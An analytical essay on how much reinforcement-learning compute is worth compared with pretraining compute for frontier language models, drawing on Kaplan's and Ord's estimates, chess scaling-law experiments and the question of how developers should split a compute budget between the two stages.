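In this example, RL adds the same number of points to every base model, but its value as a multiple of pretraining compute grows more than sixteenfold as the base model's compute rises a thousandfold. Once the remaining distance is 0.04 or less, no pretraining run could add 10 points, so the gain is infinite. The formula underestimates the gain in the last case. Using the 5.1 points added by the next tenfold increase in compute, it gives 90 instead of 166, because the curve keeps flattening over the compute needed to match RL. If returns are diminishing, a slope measured near the base model therefore understates the value of RL.

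In the *EvoLM* experiments of Qi and colleagues, RL added 5.9 points to a 1-billion-parameter model and 4.4 points to a 4-billion-parameter model, both pretrained on 80 billion tokens. Four times as many pretraining tokens added only 2 points to the smaller model, so RL was worth about a 60-fold increase in tokens if that slope continued. Doubling the tokens added 10.7 points to the larger model, so RL was worth only about a 1.3-fold increase. The estimate of 60 is very uncertain, since it extrapolates far beyond the largest run from differences of a point or so. But almost all of the difference between the two estimates comes from how much extra pretraining helped, and very little from how much RL added.

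### What the frontier scores imply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published scores that allow a similar calculation for commercial models. He was replying to a proposal by Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan objected that loss doesn't measure what RL adds, and used OpenAI's own models as an example. The AECI in the table is Anthropic's capability index. The last column assumes that GPT-4.5 took ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, which gives a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute.

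| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI | Points above GPT-4o | Equivalent factor of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | – | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 10 | 10 (assumed) |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 15.5 | 35 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 22 | 160 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, so their base models were probably about equally strong. Most of the difference between their scores must then come from later training. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better base model but no comparable RL, and it scored 12 points below o3. Under the tenfold assumption, OpenAI would have needed about 160 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute to reach o3's score by pretraining alone.

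Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* puts the pretraining behind models like o3 at about 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run 160 times larger would have taken about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. By comparison, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Kaplan.

Kaplan gives a similar series for Anthropic. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had similar losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Only 3.7 was a reasoning model. If Anthropic's models also gain 10 points for each tenfold increase in pretraining compute, the step from 3.6 to 3.7 was worth 5 times as much pretraining compute, compared with 35 times for the step from GPT-4o to o1. This does not show that OpenAI's base model responded better to RL, because neither company has published how much RL compute these models received, and the two companies' losses are not comparable.

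### Why the factor could be 10 or 1,000

The tenfold figure for GPT-4.5's pretraining compute relative to GPT-4o's is an assumption, because OpenAI has not published the compute for either model. Raschka would like to see OpenAI's loss chart redrawn with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. If GPT-4.5 took m times GPT-4o's compute, o3's gain is m raised to the power of 2.2, so an error in m becomes a proportionally larger error in the gain.

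| GPT-4.5's pretraining compute relative to GPT-4o's | Gain for o1 | Gain for o3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.5 | 11 |
| 10 times | 35 | 160 |
| 30 times | 190 | 1,800 |

OpenAI also kept improving its ordinary post-training between the releases of GPT-4o (May 2024), GPT-4.5 (February 2025) and o3 (April 2025). The 3-point rise from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.6, neither of which was a reasoning model, gives some idea of how much such improvements can add within a few months. If 3 of o3's 22 points came from these improvements, the gain from RL is equivalent to a 79-fold increase in pretraining compute, down from 160-fold. If 3 of GPT-4.5's 10 points did, a tenfold increase in pretraining compute is worth only 7 points, and the gain from RL rises to about 1,400-fold. If both are true, it is about 520-fold. Correcting for ordinary post-training can therefore raise the estimate of what RL is worth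 as well as lower it.

The calculation also extrapolates, because none of the models in the table reached 149 without heavy RL. It assumes that pretraining beyond GPT-4.5 would have kept adding 10 points per tenfold increase in compute for another 12 points. If each tenfold increase had added only 8 points, the gain for o3 would be about 320. The extrapolation also depends on the choice of scale, because a trend that is straight on this scale would be curved on another.

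The loss figures are also limited because OpenAI measures them only on code, and two base models with the same loss on that code can differ in what they know about medicine or law. Mowshowitz notes that the amount of held-out data is small and that Ord suspects the shape of the curve may be a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. An error of 0.002 would not matter much when comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o, whose losses differ by 0.028.

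The gain can also be expressed as a reduction in pretraining loss, which avoids guessing at FLOP. GPT-4.5's base model had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher. At that rate, o3's 22-point gain corresponds to a loss about 0.062 lower. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year in 2022–2025, so the training that turned a GPT-4o-class base into o3 was worth nearly three years of pretraining progress at that pace. This estimate still attributes all of GPT-4.5's advantage to its base model.

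### Longer reasoning is part of the gain

The compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute. A reasoning model also uses more inference compute, the compute needed to produce answers, because it writes a long chain of reasoning first. Some of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 therefore comes from inference compute.

Ord argues that most of the gain in the first reasoning models came from longer chains of thought. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which was probably close to its starting point, and plotted benchmark accuracy against the number of tokens each model wrote. Claude 3.7's scores lie along a line that rises steadily with the logarithm of the token count, and Claude 3.6 lies only slightly below that line. RL had therefore improved the model a little at equal length, and the rest of the improvement came from chains of thought up to about 30 times longer.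 On three benchmarks, RL added between 4 and 9 percentage points at equal length, which was between 8% and 37% of the total gain, while the additional length added between 15 and 45 points.

If those shares applied to o3's 22 AECI points, RL would account for about 2 to 8 points when answers are the same length, and its compute-equivalent gain would be about 1.5 to 7 instead of 160. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, whose data Ord used, attributed about half of the improvement to RL, which would make the gain about 13. They compared the base model with the reasoning model after switching its thinking mode off. The reasoning model's answers were still about twice as long as the base model's, so longer answers may explain part of the improvement they attributed to RL.

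An obvious objection to Ord is that dividing the gain between RL and inference compute is artificial. A model that has had no RL gains little from being told to think 30 times longer, and RL taught Claude 3.7 to use the additional tokens. RL and inference compute are complements in the strict sense used for pretraining and RL, since each is worth much more with the other. Assigning the joint gain to either one is therefore arbitrary. The same objection would apply to dividing a model's ability into a part from pretraining and a part from RL.

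The split matters to a company's budget because training uses compute once, while long reasoning uses it on every question. Ord points out that developers already spend more on running their models than on training them, so a thirtyfold increase in compute per answer is a very large expense. A bigger pretraining run has a similar drawback if it produces a larger model, because each token then takes more compute. A fair comparison would hold compute per answer equal, which the AECI figures do not allow.

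It is therefore worth reporting two compute-equivalent gains for any RL run, one measured with the models at equal inference compute and the other with each model reasoning for as long as that helps it. The first is useful to someone who sells millions of short answers, and the second to a laboratory that wants to know whether a model can solve a research problem at all.

### Ord's estimate of the exchange rate

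This section has so far covered what a whole RL run is worth, but a developer who has already done some RL needs to know what ten times more RL compute would be worth. Ord gives the best-known pessimistic estimate.

He started from two graphs that OpenAI published when it launched o1. Both plot accuracy on AIME, a competition mathematics exam, against the logarithm of compute. One varies RL compute and the other inference compute, each over a factor of about 100. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The RL line is half as steep, so RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude of compute for the same improvement. Going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute.

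A later OpenAI graph, covering the training of o1 and o3, supports this rule. As RL compute grew 10,000-fold, accuracy on a version of AIME rose from about 26% to 88%.

Ord then checked the rule on other benchmarks. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1, so the rule implies that o3 can match o1 with about a third of the tokens. OpenAI's charts show that it does. GPT-5 needs about a third of o3's tokens to match o3's performance on software engineering tasks and graduate-level science questions. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, though Ord infers that increase only from the rule.

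To compare RL with pretraining, Ord used two older estimates, one from experiments with board games, that a 100-fold increase in training compute is worth about a 1,000-fold increase in inference. A 1,000-fold increase in inference is in turn worth a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute. If so, it takes 1,000 times the RL compute to match a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute, and a 10-fold increase in RL compute is worth only about a 2.2-fold increase in pretraining compute.

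Kaplan's figures suggest that RL compute is worth more than Ord estimates. OpenAI's o3 used ten times o1's RL compute and, with nearly the same loss, scored 6.5 AECI points higher. If a tenfold increase in pretraining compute is worth 10 points, matching it would take about 35 times the RL compute, compared with 1,000 times under Ord's estimate.

The two estimates would agree if GPT-4.5 had used 3.3 times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4o, rather than ten times. Reasoning length could also explain some of the difference, because Ord compared models at equal numbers of tokens where he could, while part of o3's AECI advantage over o1 may come from reasoning for longer.

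Even at Ord's rate, the early RL runs were worthwhile because they used so little compute. If the RL for o1 added 1% to the compute of pretraining, the tenfold increase for o3 raised the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, a 9% increase for a model that needed a third of the tokens. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord concluded in November 2025 that one or two more such increases were feasible, but that a further millionfold increase, the equivalent of one jump between early GPT generations, was not.

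The weakest step in this estimate is the conversion from inference to pretraining, since both studies behind it predate reasoning models. The size of the early GPT jumps may also be a poor benchmark. If pretraining now adds fewer points per tenfold increase in compute than it did between GPT-2 and GPT-4, RL compute would have to grow less than a millionfold to match a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute.

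RL can also teach skills that ordinary text hardly contains, such as operating a particular piece of software through hundreds of steps. No practical amount of pretraining on such text would match RL on those tasks, so the compute-equivalent gain is either very large or meaningless. Ord's evidence comes mostly from tests on which more pretraining and longer reasoning also help. A developer could rationally put most of its compute into RL for skills like software use, even if RL were a poor substitute for pretraining for improving at competition maths.

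Progress has been fast since Ord wrote, but it doesn't settle the question. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155 on the public ECI in December 2025, almost 5 points above GPT-5 Pro two months earlier. Its base model's loss was still close to GPT-4's. This is compatible with the additional jump or two that Ord allowed for. OpenAI's base models then began to improve too, so later scores no longer show the effect of RL alone.

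Ord's data also cannot show whether the same RL would be worth more or less on a better base model. He derived his rule from o1, o3 and GPT-5, whose base models all had nearly the same measured strength, so he estimated the value of RL at only one point on the pretraining curve.

### Filling in the missing model

Testing whether the gain from RL changes with the base model requires comparing a weaker and a stronger base, each with and without heavy RL. Kaplan's figures cover three of these four models.

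| | Without heavy RL | With heavy RL |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker base (loss about 0.90) | GPT-4o: 127 | o3: 149 |
| Stronger base (loss about 0.88) | GPT-4.5: 137 | ? |

The comparison lacks a model that combines GPT-4.5's base with the same RL that OpenAI gave o3. Its score would distinguish quite well between the possible relationships between the two kinds of compute. The predictions below still assume that GPT-4.5 took ten times GPT-4o's pretraining compute and that a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 10 points.

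| Relationship | Predicted AECI | Points RL adds to the stronger base | Compute-equivalent gain on the stronger base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 149 | 12 | 17 |
| Additive | 159 | 22 | 160 |
| Multiplicative | above 159 | more than 22 | more than 160 |

If pretraining and RL compute were perfect substitutes, the RL run behind o3 would be worth about 157 units of pretraining, each the size of GPT-4o's, and the nine additional units in GPT-4.5 would hardly matter. A result between 149 and 159 would mean that RL and a better base partly supply the same abilities. The experimenter would also have to decide what "the same RL" means, since a larger model gets fewer attempts from the same number of FLOP.

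GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, is the closest to the missing model because, as Mowshowitz notes, its loss is similar to GPT-4.5's. The models can be compared on the public ECI if GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, stands in for GPT-4o. GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-4.5 scores 137. Of the models with heavy RL on a weaker base, o3-pro scores 149, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, and GPT-5.2 Pro scores 155. GPT-5.5 Pro scores 162.

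| Base | Without heavy RL | With heavy RL | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, with o3-pro as the RL model | 126 | 149 | 23 |
| Weaker, with GPT-5.2 Pro as the RL model | 126 | 155 | 29 |
| Stronger, with GPT-5.5 Pro as the RL model | 137 | 162 | 25 |

The stronger base gained 2 points more than the weaker one had gained by o3-pro, but 4 points less than the weaker one had gained by GPT-5.2 Pro. The sign depends on the comparison model, presumably because GPT-5.2 Pro had much more RL than o3-pro. OpenAI has not published the RL compute for any of these models. GPT-5.5 came out ten months after o3-pro and four months after GPT-5.2 Pro, and it very probably had more RL than either, along with better RL methods and environments. The gain listed in the table for the stronger base therefore includes the effect of these differences as well as any effect of the base itself.

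How much of GPT-5.5 Pro's 6.6-point lead over GPT-5.2 Pro comes from its better base model depends on how much RL compute each model used. If they used the same amount, the base accounts for the whole lead. If GPT-5.5 used ten times as much, and a tenfold increase is worth the 6.5 points that separate o1 from o3 on the AECI, RL accounts for nearly all of it. This estimate is rough because the 6.5 points come from a different index.

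More RL for GPT-5.5 makes the stronger base look better, so the comparison should exaggerate any positive interaction between a better base and RL, but it shows none. Without heavy RL, the better base was worth about 11 ECI points (GPT-4.5 over GPT-4), and with heavy RL it was worth at most 6.6. Taken at face value, this suggests that the gains from a better base and from RL overlap somewhat when capability is measured in ECI points.

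This evidence is weak, however. The interval for GPT-4's score runs from 115 to 133, and at the upper end the better base would have added only 4 points without RL, which would make the interaction positive instead of an overlap. GPT-4 is also older and had worse ordinary post-training than GPT-4.5, which probably exaggerates what the better base contributed on its own. The intervals for the two Pro models are consistent with a lead of about 2 to 12 points. GPT-5.5's base may have needed fewer FLOP than GPT-4.5's to reach a similar loss, because OpenAI had more than a year to make its training more efficient. It may also take less compute to run, which would have allowed more RL attempts for the same compute.

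Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give a larger sample. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the pretraining loss of the base models behind 19 reasoning models. The reasoning models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He adjusted for differences between tokenizers and used text newer than any of the models' training data. He then used a linear formula to predict each reasoning model's ECI from its release date and its base model's loss.

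At a fixed loss, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year (interval 4.8 to 9.0), about 52% of the yearly improvement at the open-weight frontier. Measuring loss on web text instead of code hardly changed the result. If a tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds 10 points, this gain is worth about a fivefold increase in pretraining compute every year. The 10-point figure comes from OpenAI's models, and the yearly gain includes everything apart from the base model, such as larger RL runs, better methods and longer reasoning.

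Ivanov's formula has no interaction term, so it assumes that a year of post-training progress adds the same number of points to every base model. The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores, so a large interaction is unlikely. A moderate one could go undetected, because newer models tend to have better bases and 19 models are too few to separate the two effects with confidence.

The frontier data therefore give no sign that RL adds more index points to a stronger base, although RL does add more accuracy points to a stronger base in the chess law of Shen and colleagues. The amount of pretraining compute that RL is worth may well rise with the base even if the gain in points is constant. If scores are close to linear in loss, as Ivanov's fit suggests, and each further tenfold increase in pretraining compute lowers loss by less, then each increase adds fewer points, and matching a constant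 gain from RL takes an ever larger multiple of pretraining compute. In the illustrative table near the start of the section, that multiple rose from 10 to 166 while the gain from RL stayed the same.

How fast the pretraining compute equivalent of RL rises with the base model depends on how much pretraining adds beyond GPT-4.5. We can't measure that from these scores, because it would take a stronger base model without heavy RL, and GPT-4.5 is the strongest one in Kaplan's comparison. In the ECI table, RL added 25 points to the stronger base. That gain is equivalent to about 320 times as much pretraining compute if each tenfold increase still adds 10 points there, and 100,000 times as much if each adds only 5.

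## How to split a compute budget between the two stages

A developer can divide a compute budget by comparing what one more unit would add in each stage, without knowing the value of a whole RL run. If the unit would add more in RL than in pretraining, moving it to RL improves the model. The developer should keep moving compute until one more unit would add the same amount in either stage.

### The rule for the best share

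On the additive reading, S = a log₁₀ P + b log₁₀ R. One more FLOP of pretraining then adds a/(P ln 10) points, and one more FLOP of RL adds b/(R ln 10). Setting the two equal gives a/P = b/R, so

RL share = R/(P + R) = b/(a + b)

The best RL share of the compute budget is the points gained from a tenfold increase in RL compute, divided by the sum of the points gained from a tenfold increase in each stage's compute. In the reference example, a tenfold increase adds 10 points for pretraining and 5 for RL, so the best RL share is 5/15, or one third. The share doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so it is the same for small and large laboratories.

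If a developer has 300 units of compute and spends 200 on pretraining and 100 on RL, the last unit in each stage adds about 0.022 points. With 150 on each, the last unit of pretraining adds 0.029 points and the last unit of RL only 0.014, so the developer should move some compute back to pretraining.

The same rule works for other functions if a and b are the slopes at the split the developer has chosen. These slopes may change with the budget, and so may the best share. Perfect substitutes are the exception, because the developer should then put the whole budget into whichever stage improves the model more per unit of compute.

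The share applies to whichever resource is scarce, because a decade is a factor of ten in either GPU-hours or FLOP. In the reference example, a developer short of GPU-hours should therefore use one third of them on RL. In the hypothetical run from the first section, each FLOP of RL took 3.75 times as much GPU time as a FLOP of pretraining, so a third of the GPU-hours would be only about 12% of the FLOP.

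### The cost of a wrong split

The table shows what happens in the reference example when a developer picks a different share. The last column is the part of the budget that the developer could have saved by using the best split to reach the same score.

| RL share | Points lost | Budget wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9 | 60% |
| 5% | 2.6 | 33% |
| 10% | 1.3 | 18% |
| 20% | 0.3 | 5% |
| 33% | 0 | 0% |
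| 50% | 0.4 | 6% |
| 70% | 1.9 | 25% |
| 90% | 6.1 | 61% |

An RL share anywhere between 20% and 50% is nearly as good as the optimum, so a developer can be quite wrong about the slopes without wasting much compute. If it believed that a tenfold increase in RL compute added 3 points when it really added 5, it would choose a share of 23% and waste less than 3% of its budget. Very small shares are much worse, so a developer still at 1% has a lot to gain by raising its share, though it can only make that gain once.

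How much a poor split wastes depends on the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in this example. Under the constant-elasticity form with equal weights, the best split is half and half. A developer who instead spends 10% on RL wastes 20% of the budget if the elasticity is 2, 40% if it is 1, 64% if it is 0.5, and 80% if the two kinds of compute must be used in fixed proportions. The ceilings estimated for the smallest chess models suggest an elasticity below 1, at least for long RL runs on weak base models, so a poor split in those cases would waste more than the first table implies.

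### The shares in the chess experiment

Shen and colleagues looked for the best split directly. For each of their four model sizes, they recorded which amount of pretraining gave the highest pass@1 after RL at each total budget. The rest of the budget went to RL, so the best amount of pretraining determines the best split.

For the 20-million-parameter model, the RL share along this frontier rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. At small budgets, the extra RL made possible by stopping pretraining early did not make up for the weaker starting point. These shares are for pass@1, and the best split for pass@16 would include more pretraining.

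Part of the rise in the RL share may come from the fine-tuning stage. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned every model with three passes over the same 33,000 puzzles, about 0.3 billion tokens in total. That is more than the smallest pretraining run in the wider sweep, but less than 1% of the largest. Because they count fine-tuning in the total budget, this fixed amount of compute lowers the RL share at the lowest budgets but barely affects it at the highest.

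To cover combinations that nobody had run, the researchers scored hypothetical recipes with their fitted law, using pretraining loss predicted from model size and tokens. They considered 13 model sizes from 20 million to 2 billion parameters and 260 budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, with about 400 possible splits for each. The RL share at the budget where each size first became the best choice rose from about 20% for the 50-million-parameter model to 28% for the 680-million-parameter one.

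That change matters little because the optimum is so flat. If the true best share were 28% and a developer used 20%, it would waste roughly 2% of its budget. Shen and colleagues also report a flat optimum, with a band of shares whose predicted scores are all within half a point of the best. The law's errors of 1 to 2 points are larger than that, so it cannot locate the best share precisely. We can be more confident that the best share rises with the budget, because the whole band moves up as the budget grows, and changing the law's reference level of RL compute shifts the shares by only a few points.

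Shen and colleagues also searched for the best way to divide pretraining compute between a larger model and more text. The usual guide is the Chinchilla rule, under which model size and training tokens grow in proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Wolfe traces the rule to a study of more than 400 language models. The constants are different for chess, where the best models were smaller and trained on more text than the rule suggests, so Shen and colleagues refitted it to their own runs. The recipes that performed best after RL used close to the number of tokens given by the refitted rule. Planning for RL therefore changed how much compute should go to pretraining, but had little effect on how to divide that compute between model size and text.

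*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* studies a simplified mathematical model in which pretraining learns to compress unlabelled data, fine-tuning corrects each of six decisions using labels that are sometimes wrong, and RL gives a reward only when all six decisions are right. The best split gives pretraining the largest share of compute at every budget studied. The best RL share first rises with the budget and then falls, because a longer fine-tuning stage also raises the level that RL eventually reaches. Noisier labels shift the best split back towards RL. Each stage is a single-layer network with pretrained features that later training can't change, so the numbers mean little for language models, but the results are still a reason not to assume that the chess trend continues indefinitely.

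### Why the best share can rise without complementarity

The rule contains only the ratio of the two slopes, so the RL share rises if RL's slope goes up or if pretraining's slope goes down. A rising share therefore doesn't prove that pretraining makes RL more productive.

The table compares two versions of the reference example, and in both the best share for RL starts at one third. In the first, RL always adds 5 points per decade and does not interact with pretraining, while the points pretraining adds per decade fall by a fifth each time the budget grows tenfold. The second uses the formula from the definitions section with an interaction of one point, S = 10p + 5r + pr.

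| Budget, relative to the start | Best RL share: falling returns, no interaction | Best RL share: interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 38% | 35% |
| 100 | 44% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 49% | 38% |

Diminishing returns affect the best split of compute more than the interaction between the two stages does. The interaction makes each stage more valuable as compute on the other increases, so its effects on the split partly cancel.

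A constant share also doesn't rule out complementarity. In the constant-elasticity form, the best ratio of RL to pretraining compute is the same at every budget, whatever the elasticity. This holds even if RL compute is useless beyond a fixed proportion of pretraining compute.

The chess law shows this ambiguity in real data. Under the refitted Chinchilla rule, increasing pretraining compute tenfold closes about 44% of the gap between the loss and its floor. Combining that with the fitted scores gives rough slopes for both stages at three of the example losses used earlier.

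| Pretraining loss | Accuracy points per decade: pretraining | Accuracy points per decade: RL | Log-odds per decade: pretraining | Log-odds per decade: RL | Best RL share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 11.4 | 2.6 | 0.93 | 0.23 | about 19% |
| 0.50 | 13.8 | 3.8 | 0.75 | 0.22 | about 22% |
| 0.45 | 11.3 | 5.5 | 0.46 | 0.23 | about 33% |

These shares ignore the small effect of pretraining on RL's slope, but they are close to the 20% to 28% that the full search found. In accuracy points, RL's slope doubles while pretraining's returns to its starting value, which looks like complementarity. In log-odds, RL's slope stays constant while pretraining's halves, which looks like ordinary diminishing returns. The best share is practically the same on either scale, because changing the scale multiplies both slopes by the same factor. A developer can therefore use the share without deciding which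 description is right, but the share is also not evidence for either one.

Regulation could also raise RL's share of compute. If companies agreed to cap only pretraining, all further compute would go to RL, regardless of the returns. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan raised this objection to limiting pretraining alone, and that he expects such limits could add alignment and safety risks.

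### What the frontier slopes imply, and what developers report

The previous section's two estimates of what RL compute is worth each imply a best share of the compute budget for RL. On Kaplan's figures, a tenfold increase in RL compute added 6.5 index points and a tenfold increase in pretraining compute added an assumed 10, so the best share for RL is 39%. Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth a third as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, which gives a best share of 25%.

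The two estimates differ by a factor of nearly 30 in the RL compute needed to replace a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. Yet a developer who followed one estimate when the other was correct would waste only about 5% of its compute budget. Much of the argument over how well RL scales therefore matters less for this year's split than for forecasts that span several orders of magnitude of compute.

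These figures are hard to compare with practice because few companies publish the split. Laboratories usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that McCandlish has confirmed that Anthropic's figure of less than 10²⁶ FLOP for most of its 2026 Claude models includes RL. A limit on the total is compatible with any split, but it rules out a large RL run on top of a pretraining run of nearly 10²⁶ FLOP.

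In November 2026, Lambert described complete, frontier-scale post-training as rapidly moving out of reach for outside researchers, much as pretraining had by early 2023. This is consistent with RL compute rising, but it is weaker evidence that RL's share of total compute is rising, because pretraining runs may have grown too.

The 2025 figures are growth rates in RL compute. It grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and a passage that Wolfe quotes describes a similar leap from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. Outside estimates put Grok 4's RL compute close to its pretraining compute, or nearly half of the total. If o1's RL had added 1% to its pretraining compute, RL's share would have been about 9% for o3 and 50% after one more tenfold increase, which is past both estimates of the optimum. After that, RL compute can grow only about as fast as the total budget without becoming wasteful.

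DeepSeek supplied the most concrete figure. R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. The 3.75% quoted for R1-Zero is the ratio of that to pretraining, which implies about 2.7 million GPU-hours of pretraining and makes RL 3.6% of the combined GPU-hours. At the rate in the first section's example, RL would be only about 1% of the FLOP.

The table applies the two frontier estimates to these shares.

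| RL share | Budget wasted if 25% is best (Ord) | Budget wasted if 39% is best (Kaplan's figures) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% (R1-Zero) | 26% | 48% |
| 9% (o3, if o1's RL added 1%) | 10% | 28% |
| 50% (roughly Grok 4) | 12% | 2% |

By this measure, R1-Zero had far too little RL and Grok 4 had somewhat too much or about the right amount. The comparison is crude because the slopes come from OpenAI's models and the companies may not count the same things. DeepSeek had also already trained its base model when it began RL, so it was not choosing a split from scratch.

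All these shares are large by the standards of a few years ago. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies*, leaving at most a tenth for everything else. Epoch AI also notes that developers now spend substantial compute on synthetic data, reward models and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), which regulatory counts often miss. Whether a company counts this work as pretraining, RL or neither can change its reported share by more than the gap between the two estimates above.

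### One base model, many RL runs

The rule so far assumes that a developer pretrains once, runs RL once and releases the result. In practice, developers build several models from one base model. Tests of the models' knowledge of dated events suggest that GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all come from GPT-4o's original pretraining run, and o3 probably does too.

Suppose a developer makes n models from one base, values them equally and gives each its own RL run. A better base now improves all n models, which makes pretraining n times as valuable, but the RL compute must also cover n runs. The two effects cancel, so the best total share for RL is still b/(a + b). In the reference example with five models, pretraining gets 67% of the compute and each RL run gets just under 7%. Anyone who compared one model's RL run with the full pretraining run would calculate an RL share of 9% and might conclude that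 the developer was neglecting RL.

The calculation changes when the base already exists. Its compute is spent, so the whole of the next budget can go to RL. Say the old base took 100 units and the developer now has B units. It can keep the old base and put all of B into RL, or pretrain a new one with 2B/3 and use B/3 for RL. In the reference example, the new base wins when

10 log₁₀(2B/300) > 5 log₁₀ 3

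which means that B has to exceed about 260 units. A developer should therefore keep its old base until the next model's budget is around 2.6 times what the old pretraining run took. Below that point the best RL share of new spending is 100%, even though the best share over the lifetime of the base is one third. A developer that builds on another company's base model, as the coding-tool maker Cursor has done, starts in the same position.

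Better pretraining methods lower the threshold for switching to a new base. If one FLOP of pretraining now achieves what two did before, the threshold falls to about 130 units. It also falls if the developer expects to build several more models on the new base. The calculation assumes that RL on the old base keeps adding 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, so the developer should switch sooner if those gains are approaching a ceiling.

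### Serving, tasks and time

A model uses compute in serving as well as in training. Training on a token takes about three times as many FLOP as generating one, so serving has used as much compute as pretraining once users have generated three times as many tokens as the model saw in pretraining. Serving compute grows with model size but not with the number of pretraining tokens or RL steps, so counting it favours a smaller model with more of both. Shen and colleagues cite work by Roberts and colleagues, who found that pretraining a model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends can be the best use of compute once inference is included. RL does increase serving compute, though, when it teaches a model to write longer answers.

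How developers divide the RL budget also matters. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides RL compute into generating attempts, updating the model and scoring the answers, and recommends that researchers report all three. Two developers with the same RL share could get quite different slopes if they divide that compute differently. Wilhelm suggests using small pilot runs to find a good division before an expensive run, but does not promise that the result will carry over to new tests.

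The rule also assumes that there are enough tasks to train on. In the chess experiment, an RL run of 5,000 steps went through its 62,300 puzzles about 20 times. Such repetition may eventually flatten the slope, as it did in the *EvoLM* experiments, where accuracy stopped improving somewhere between eight and sixteen passes. A developer can buy more tasks, but that leaves less money for compute. If spending ten times as much on tasks added 2 points in the reference example, the same derivation would give tasks 2/17 of the budget, or 12%, with 29% for RL compute and 59% for pretraining. RL would still get half as much compute as pretraining, but both would get less.

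Time is harder to fit into the formula, because more GPUs can't shorten every part of an RL run. Each update needs attempts from a recent version of the model, and extra GPUs can't speed up a single long attempt beyond a certain point. If every update had to wait for a new batch of 93-minute attempts, the median length at Microsoft AI, 1,000 updates would take about 65 days with any number of chips. Systems that keep generating attempts while the model updates can go faster, but the model then learns from attempts by a slightly older version. A company with a release date may run out of time before it reaches the RL share calculated from the slopes. It would do better to use the leftover compute for more attempts per update, another model's RL run, or pretraining the next base model.

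## Whether larger pretraining runs are still needed

By the previous section's rule, keeping an old base model was better until the next model's compute budget reached about 2.6 times the compute used for the old pretraining run. OpenAI kept base models of roughly the same strength for almost three years while its finished models improved greatly, which is the main evidence that developers no longer need larger pretraining runs. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both moved to much stronger base models, making it possible to check what a stronger base adds when RL compute is already large.

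### The argument that they are not

The argument has four premises:

1. OpenAI's base models hardly improved between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025).
2. The capability of its finished models rose greatly over the same period.
3. RL and longer reasoning caused most of that rise.
4. Developers can go on increasing RL and inference compute.

If all four hold, a developer could stop enlarging its pretraining runs and keep improving its models for some time.

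The losses and scores of GPT-4o, o1 and o3, compared earlier, are good evidence for the first two.

The link to RL and reasoning is also fairly strong. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later models. On three of the measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump at the start and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

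The difference in timing between companies also suggests that RL caused the speedup. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist looked at each developer's ECI scores separately. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, and each company sped up only once. nostalgebraist attributes the difference to Anthropic starting large-scale RL later.

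But Epoch AI warns that RL, longer reasoning and heavier use of inference compute all arrived within a few months, so the curves cannot separate their effects. The three measures that sped up also cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index from a machine-learning test called WeirdML V2, which gives a model no tools and five attempts to submit working code. Recent RL has not concentrated on that kind of task. The index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change, but the result is a reason not to assume that RL improved performance on every kind of task.

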